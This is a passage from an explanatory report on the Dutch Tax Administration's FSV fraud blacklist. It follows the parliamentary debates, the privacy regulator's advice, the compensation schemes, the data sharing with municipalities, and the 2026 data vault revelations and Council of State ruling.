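This was stricter than the FSV, in which officials could enter a tip they did not believe and leave it there. This time the ministry also consulted the AP beforehand under article 36 of the GDPR, a duty Omtzigt had asked about in 2020. It submitted the plan on 22 March 2022 and identified two high risks: the law did not clearly regulate the basis for the processing, and some of the measures for recording data and accounting for their use would not be ready at the start.

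The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), answered in its *Advies beoordelen en bepalen voorgestelde behandelwijze* of 21 July 2022 that neither was the kind of risk for which article 36 is intended. A legal basis is a condition for processing data at all, and the ministry could solve the other problem by waiting until the measures were in place. The AP therefore had no duty to advise, but it made an exception because of the number of people involved and the possible consequences for them, and advised against starting.

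The AP's most important objection was that the data protection impact assessment covered only the middle of the process. It left out what inspectors would eventually do with a signal, and several types of signal, including internal ones and those from foreign tax authorities. The AP could not judge the risks to people on that basis, and it thought the Tax Administration could not either. The Tax Administration also did not know how much signals helped to reduce unpaid tax, which makes it difficult to argue that it needs to collect them. It had said too little about the harm to people who had been reported but had not committed fraud. The AP also warned that wrong or discriminatory FSV data might remain in other systems and influence how officials assessed new signals.

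Omtzigt argued that the TSV, the replacement for the old list, showed the Tax Administration's priorities. He said it had found the time and money to work hard on the TSV for two and a half years while the people on the old list waited, and the result still did not meet the most basic privacy rules. His description of the AP's advice was blunt but broadly fair, because a legal basis is one of the most basic requirements. The AP did see some steps in the right direction.

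Omtzigt was less accurate about the data protection officer. He said that, according to the AP, the Tax Administration had not adopted the officer's recommendations on the FSV. But the AP was writing about the TSV, and it said that it was not always clear how the Tax Administration had dealt with the officer's advice or why it had not followed it. Van Rij promised to release the correspondence and sent it to the Tweede Kamer on 8 November.

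Doing without signals also has drawbacks. Idsinga had heard from officials that the Tax Administration was doing relatively few checks, partly because staff were anxious and unsure what they were allowed to do. Van Dijk feared that honest taxpayers would lose confidence if fraud went unpunished. Van Rij replied that fraud investigations were continuing, and that he preferred to hear the AP's criticism before the system started.

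The Tax Administration never put the TSV into use. In its 2026 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) wrote that the use of signals had almost stopped after the FSV closed. The Tax Administration had since identified about forty types of report that it wanted to use again and had resumed five, including prosecutors' reports of seized cash. All five came from public bodies, and the programme did not cover tips from citizens and companies. Much as Omtzigt had argued about risk profiles, the AP wrote that the risk of discrimination lies in how officials follow up signals and whom they choose to investigate, which is why the narrow scope of the TSV assessment had mattered so much.

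### A timeline and a motion on businesses

Omtzigt said he had five thick binders on the affair but no overview of what had happened when, so he had to search thousands of pages for every new lead. The official timeline stopped in March 2020. Van Rij promised to extend it to cover the period since then and the steps he was still planning, and Omtzigt asked him to include everything that had come to light in the meantime.

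In his only motion, *Motie van het lid Omtzigt*, Omtzigt (2022) asked the government to investigate fully how data about enterprises, entrepreneurs and legal persons on blacklists had been shared. He referred to an entrepreneur who was to appear on RTL that evening and who, he said, had been ruined because the authorities had shared information about him with everyone.

Van Rij initially advised against the motion. He said that companies change directors and shareholders, and that tracing them all back to 2012 would take an enormous effort. Omtzigt offered to leave out public limited companies (NVs) and cooperatives, which he thought were few. Van Rij then summarised the compromise as leaving out NVs and private limited companies (BVs), and on that basis left the decision to the Kamer. Omtzigt accepted this, but stressed that he wanted an investigation into whether data had been shared, not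 just letters to the people concerned.

This was a bigger concession than it may have seemed, because many small Dutch companies are BVs. Omtzigt assumed that most of the more than 50,000 businesses on the list were sole traders and partnerships. But the ministry had earlier counted some 55,000 of the legal entities as not being individual entrepreneurs. Some of these may have been partnerships, but the compromise could still have excluded a large share of the businesses. The motion's text did not change and still covers all legal persons.

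The Kamer adopted it unanimously on 27 September, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport Fraude Signalering Voorziening van de Belastingdienst* (2022). Omtzigt immediately asked for a proposal within about three weeks, setting out who would do the research and how. Azarkan's motion to find and close every other list that broke privacy law also passed, with only the right-wing party JA21 voting against. A second motion by Azarkan, expressing disapproval of the policy behind the FSV, failed despite Omtzigt's support.

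## Who received the data and what citizens may see, 2022 to 2026

In the debate of September 2022, Van Rij also set out who would get money. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the Tax Administration had refused about 11,000 people deductions for gifts or care costs between 2012 and 2019. It would recheck all these cases and grant any deduction it had wrongly refused, even for years outside the normal five-year limit. Another 5,000 to 14,000 people had entered debt restructuring too late or not at all, and Van Rij accepted that they had demonstrably been harmed. The 220,000 people to whom he had promised another apology would get no money unless they could prove that the listing had harmed them.

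Omtzigt had already objected to this because people could not see their own files, and Azarkan called it a reversal of the burden of proof. Van Rij disagreed, because the Tax Administration had checked all the information it had and found no harm in this group. He said that anyone whose harm it could have shown would not have been among the 220,000. That reasoning depends on the Tax Administration's records, and the FSV often did not show what had come of a suspicion. Van Rij did promise that the 6,200 people who had contacted the Tax Administration's hotline would get the information it held.

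Getting a file could be very slow. In a May 2023 committee debate, also recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Alkaya described a terminally ill woman in her sixties who had been trying to get hers for almost two years, with a lawyer's help. She wanted to prove that her listing had kept her out of debt assistance. A court had given the Tax Administration a year to hand over the file, but the deadline had passed months earlier. Van Rij said this could not be right and that he wanted it looked into.

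Omtzigt also wanted compensation to be based on a law. He thought the matter too big for a policy decision by the ministry, and wanted parliament to be able to check whether the right people and businesses were getting money. Van Rij already believed he needed a law to pay the people shut out of debt restructuring, so the two agreed on that group. Omtzigt also complained that the plans offered people nothing beyond what they could already claim in court, and no help in clearing their names with a municipality or benefits agency.

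### Who got compensation

By May 2023 the Tax Administration had sorted everyone on the list according to what it thought the listing had done to them:

| Tax Administration's conclusion | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 136,598 | None |
| An effect with a good explanation, such as a justified correction | 113,298 | None |
| An effect that called for redress | 17,337 | €375 or €750 for some, undecided for others |
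| Total | 267,233 | |

The €375 went to people the Tax Administration had kept under intensive supervision for too long, and to people who had been affected in some way by its recording of sensitive data about them. People in both groups got €750.

Stephan van Baarle, standing in for Azarkan, compared the apology letters to a baby's dummy. He was most concerned about 80,803 people whose entries contained sensitive data but who, according to the Tax Administration, had noticed no effect. Some of them had received a letter saying that the data included race or ethnic origin. Van Rij replied that this did not apply to all 80,803, and that without an effect there was no causal link on which to base a payment. He effectively treated the listing itself as harmless, although the AP had counted stigma among the harms.

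The government proposed a separate law to compensate people whose tax returns analysts had picked out for the wrong reasons. Under the bill, Rijksoverheid's *Wet compensatie wegens selectie aan de poort* (2023), they qualify if officials selected their return for manual review and no tax reason for doing so is plausible. This partly met Omtzigt's objection about proof, because missing records now counted in the taxpayer's favour. He had also asked for this kind of statute, but when the lower house voted on it in October 2023, he was the only one to vote against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Wet compensatie wegens selectie aan de poort* (2023). The voting record does not include his reasons.

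Far fewer than 11,000 people turned out to be eligible. Van Rij told the Tweede Kamer in November 2022 that a sample had found tax reasons for half of the people selected, which left at most 5,000 to compensate. Because the Tax Administration was judging its own selections, he made this estimate conditional on an independent party approving the method. An internal update of March 2024, the Belastingdienst's *Vergaderstuk MT update DEON* (2024), counted 2,501 tax returns with an average payment of €3,620, or about €9 million in total. The earlier forecast was €15 million. The first payments had just gone out, and officials were still investigating some of the other returns.

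People who had been refused debt restructuring had to wait for another law, which Van Rij expected to take a year and a half. A draft on the government's consultation website, Internetconsultatie.nl, sets the payment at €500 for every six months. It covers people whom the Tax Administration turned down because of an FSV entry, or because it had attributed their debt to intent or gross negligence. Kröger had criticised the €500 in 2022. She said the amount came from Supreme Court case law on non-material harm, whereas these people had suffered financially.

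### The right to know who received the data

On 12 January 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people who ask are entitled to know exactly who has received their personal data. An organisation may name only categories of recipients if it cannot identify them, or if it shows that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. Omtzigt asked in February how the government would apply this to the FSV.

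According to Rijksoverheid's *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt* (2023), the Tax Administration would tell people on its own initiative what it had shared about them and with which organisations. For recipients in the criminal justice system, it would consult the prosecution service and name only the category of recipient. Researchers had found disclosures concerning 505 people, plus eight others in a separate count. Most recipients had learned only that someone was in the FSV, not what the entry contained, but even that could be damaging because the register's name contained the word "fraud".

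Omtzigt also wanted people to be able to find out why they were on the list. The Council of State, the highest general administrative court, had ruled on 1 February that the GDPR does not entitle people to know what prompted a fraud investigation into them. It had also accepted the government's position that "code 88", which sent tax returns to the teams for intensive supervision, was not personal data. Omtzigt asked whether the state could hide behind such case law, given that the same court had failed to protect citizens in the benefits scandal.

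The government accepted that the code, which identifies nobody by itself, is personal data when it is in a file with someone's citizen service number. It deferred the question about the reason for an investigation to a later letter. It agreed that people can, in principle, only have data corrected if they know which data an organisation holds. But it saw no need for a policy of giving them copies of documents in which officials had recorded opinions about them.

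### Phone calls to the municipality

On 21 April, Omtzigt (2023) put 33 more questions to Van Rij in *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt*, mostly about how FSV information had reached municipalities. He asked for ten years of work instructions and for the number of disclosures, including those by phone. He also proposed that whenever the Tax Administration gives a municipality information for social services, it should send a copy to the person concerned, so that they could correct mistakes before the information spread further.

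In the debate on 25 May, Van Rij said the Tax Administration had asked municipalities to remove the information it knew about, and that they had confirmed doing so. Omtzigt thought this missed most of the problem. He read out a long list, from one of the written answers, of laws under which the Tax Administration had shared data, including those on social assistance and on integrity checks of businesses. Municipal staff had told him they could simply phone the Tax Administration. He said they then stored what they heard, and it spread to youth services and other agencies.

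His evidence for this was incomplete. The question behind that answer had been about municipal requests in general, so the list shows that there were many ways to share data, but not that FSV data was shared through them. Omtzigt also admitted that he had not read the instruction about phone calls. But Van Rij said the Tax Administration had not kept proper records of phone calls, so he could not rule out that staff had passed on FSV information that way, which he found painful. Omtzigt pointed out that about 800 employees were also allowed to copy files to USB sticks, and that nobody logged what they copied.

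When Omtzigt asked what he should tell the people who wrote to him, Van Rij advised them to contact the Tax Administration. He added that any municipal official who still had notes of a call should come forward. Omtzigt also criticised the letters the Tax Administration sent to close individual cases. People who disagreed could respond within eight weeks, but it was not clear from the letter whether it was a formal decision they could object to.

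### What the Tax Administration could trace

A month later, the Kamer passed two motions by Omtzigt. One asked the government to draw up a plan with the association of municipalities to correct unjustified fraud labels that FSV data had caused. The other asked the government to tell people on the list that it did not know who had received their information. The Belastingdienst's *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (31 January 2024) describes how the agency responded to both motions and what it had found out.

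Searches of mailboxes had found 300 disclosures by email, which mentioned 510 people. The organisations that received them checked whether they had acted on the information, found no consequences for anyone, and were asked to delete it. The searches did not cover phone calls, so in June 2023 the Tax Administration opened a hotline for people who suspected that it had shared their data. It received 506 reports, often from people who had been unable to get debt assistance or had faced extra checks elsewhere. None uncovered a disclosure from the FSV, although one revealed an unlawful disclosure unrelated to the register. The Tax Administration concluded that it could not completely rule out further disclosures.

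The result for emails is fairly solid, although the recipients were judging their own conduct. The result for phone calls is much weaker. According to the report, tax and privacy law did not allow the Tax Administration to ask another organisation about someone's FSV data, even with that person's consent. People therefore had to submit an access request to the municipality or agency themselves and report back the answer. This could only work if somebody there had recorded, years earlier, that the information came from the FSV.

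The Tax Administration considered both motions fulfilled. If it found that FSV data had gone to a municipality, the municipality would investigate whether this had led to an unjustified label, but no such case had come up. To tell people about the uncertainty, the Tax Administration publicised the hotline on its website and in a newsletter, and wrote to those who had not yet received a closing letter. People who already had one did not get a new letter, so some may never have heard that the matter was still uncertain.

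### The data vaults

In September 2022, Van Rij promised that the FSV records would stay in a digital vault. Omtzigt replied that, judging by earlier answers, it was rather difficult for people who wanted to know what had happened to get anything out, which again made it hard for them to prove their case.

In 2026 it emerged that when citizens asked for their information, the Tax Administration had not searched a data vault, a sealed store of records that ordinary searches do not reach. The Tax Administration began using the vault in 2019, and it contains an estimated 25 million files, some of them relevant to the benefits scandal and the FSV, according to the Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026). The court does not identify it as the vault Van Rij mentioned in 2022, and the two may be different.

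RTL Nieuws reported on internal documents, made public under the Dutch open government act, about the discovery. *En maar blijven liegen*, an article on Joop, the opinion site of the broadcaster BNNVARA, summarises its findings. Officials had known about the problems with the vault since mid-2025. In late September they discussed whether to inform the inspectorate for government records, which was keeping the benefits department under extra supervision. The advice was to leave the vault out of a letter to the inspectorate and to phone only once the matter was about to become public. The inspectorate heard about the problems in April 2026 and started an investigation that is due to continue into 2027.

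The State Secretaries responsible were Eelco Eerenberg for the Tax Administration and Sandra Palmen for redress in the benefits scandal. Palmen is the former official whose warning memo Omtzigt cited in 2022 as an example of a document nobody admitted to having seen. Both State Secretaries maintained that staff had found the vault by chance. This is compatible with the documents, since staff could have found it by accident and then deliberately kept quiet about it. On 18 August the government said it regretted not telling parliament sooner, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026).

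Omtzigt, who had left parliament more than a year earlier, spoke out together with Leijten. *Staatsmisdaad ten top* (Dagelijksestandaard.nl, 2026) reports that they warned that the Tax Administration had deliberately hidden a second vault from the parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal. The website is partisan, and the article paraphrases them while calling for arrests, so it is weak evidence of exactly what they said.

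Whether anyone had acted deliberately was still in dispute that autumn. Members of parliament wanted to know how the accountancy firm BDO had arrived at the final text of its report on the vault. On 1 September the government let them read, in confidence, the drafts and the comments BDO had received, according to 1848.nl's *Vertrouwelijke inzage versies BDO-rapport Datakluis* (2026). Nine days later, Eerenberg told the Kamer that he would not report his own officials to the police while it was unclear whether they had wilfully withheld documents from the parliamentary committees. Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) adds that he first wanted to wait for further investigation by BDO and the Maatoug committee.

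There may be more such sealed data environments. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Moinat*, Moinat (2026) asked the government on 22 September to have an outside firm list all those at the Ministry of Finance. The list should show who ordered each one, who had access, and whether officials had searched it in response to earlier requests for information.

The AP's reassessment in March 2026 left the Tax Administration under intensified supervision. A month later, the inspectorate learned of the vault. Van Baarle had pointed out three years earlier that the ministry did not expect the Tax Administration to comply fully with the GDPR until 2027.

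### The Council of State's ruling

On 30 September 2026, the Council of State ruled in a case that began in 2021, when two citizens asked the Minister of Finance, under the GDPR, whether they were on any Tax Administration blacklists. The minister took this as a question about the FSV and similar systems. He replied that their names were not in the FSV and that he could not check the similar systems at that point.

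The court had several FSV cases before it. To find out how the minister searched for people's data, it sent him written questions and had the director-general of the Tax Administration attend the hearing. On its own initiative, it also considered what the ministry had told parliament about the vault since the spring. The minister had left the vault out when deciding on citizens' requests, and the Tax Administration turned out to have many other sealed environments. The court therefore held that his statement that he had found nothing about the two citizens was not credible without further support.

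It also found that the minister had interpreted the request too narrowly. The two citizens wanted to know about any fraud signals the Tax Administration had kept on them, whatever the system was called. A search for "blacklists" therefore has to cover all files, applications and systems that contain or once contained such signals. The minister must now search all of these, including the vault and the other sealed environments, and then take a new decision. The two can appeal that decision directly to the Council of State.

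The order applies only to these two people, and the court did not find that they were on any list. But the reasoning matters to anyone who made a similar request and was told that the Tax Administration had found nothing, because the minister had not searched the vault for them either. The court attached the minister's answers about the FSV to the ruling so that people can use them in other cases. The ruling concerns where the minister has to search. In 2023 the court had sided with the government on a separate question, whether people may learn why officials suspected them.
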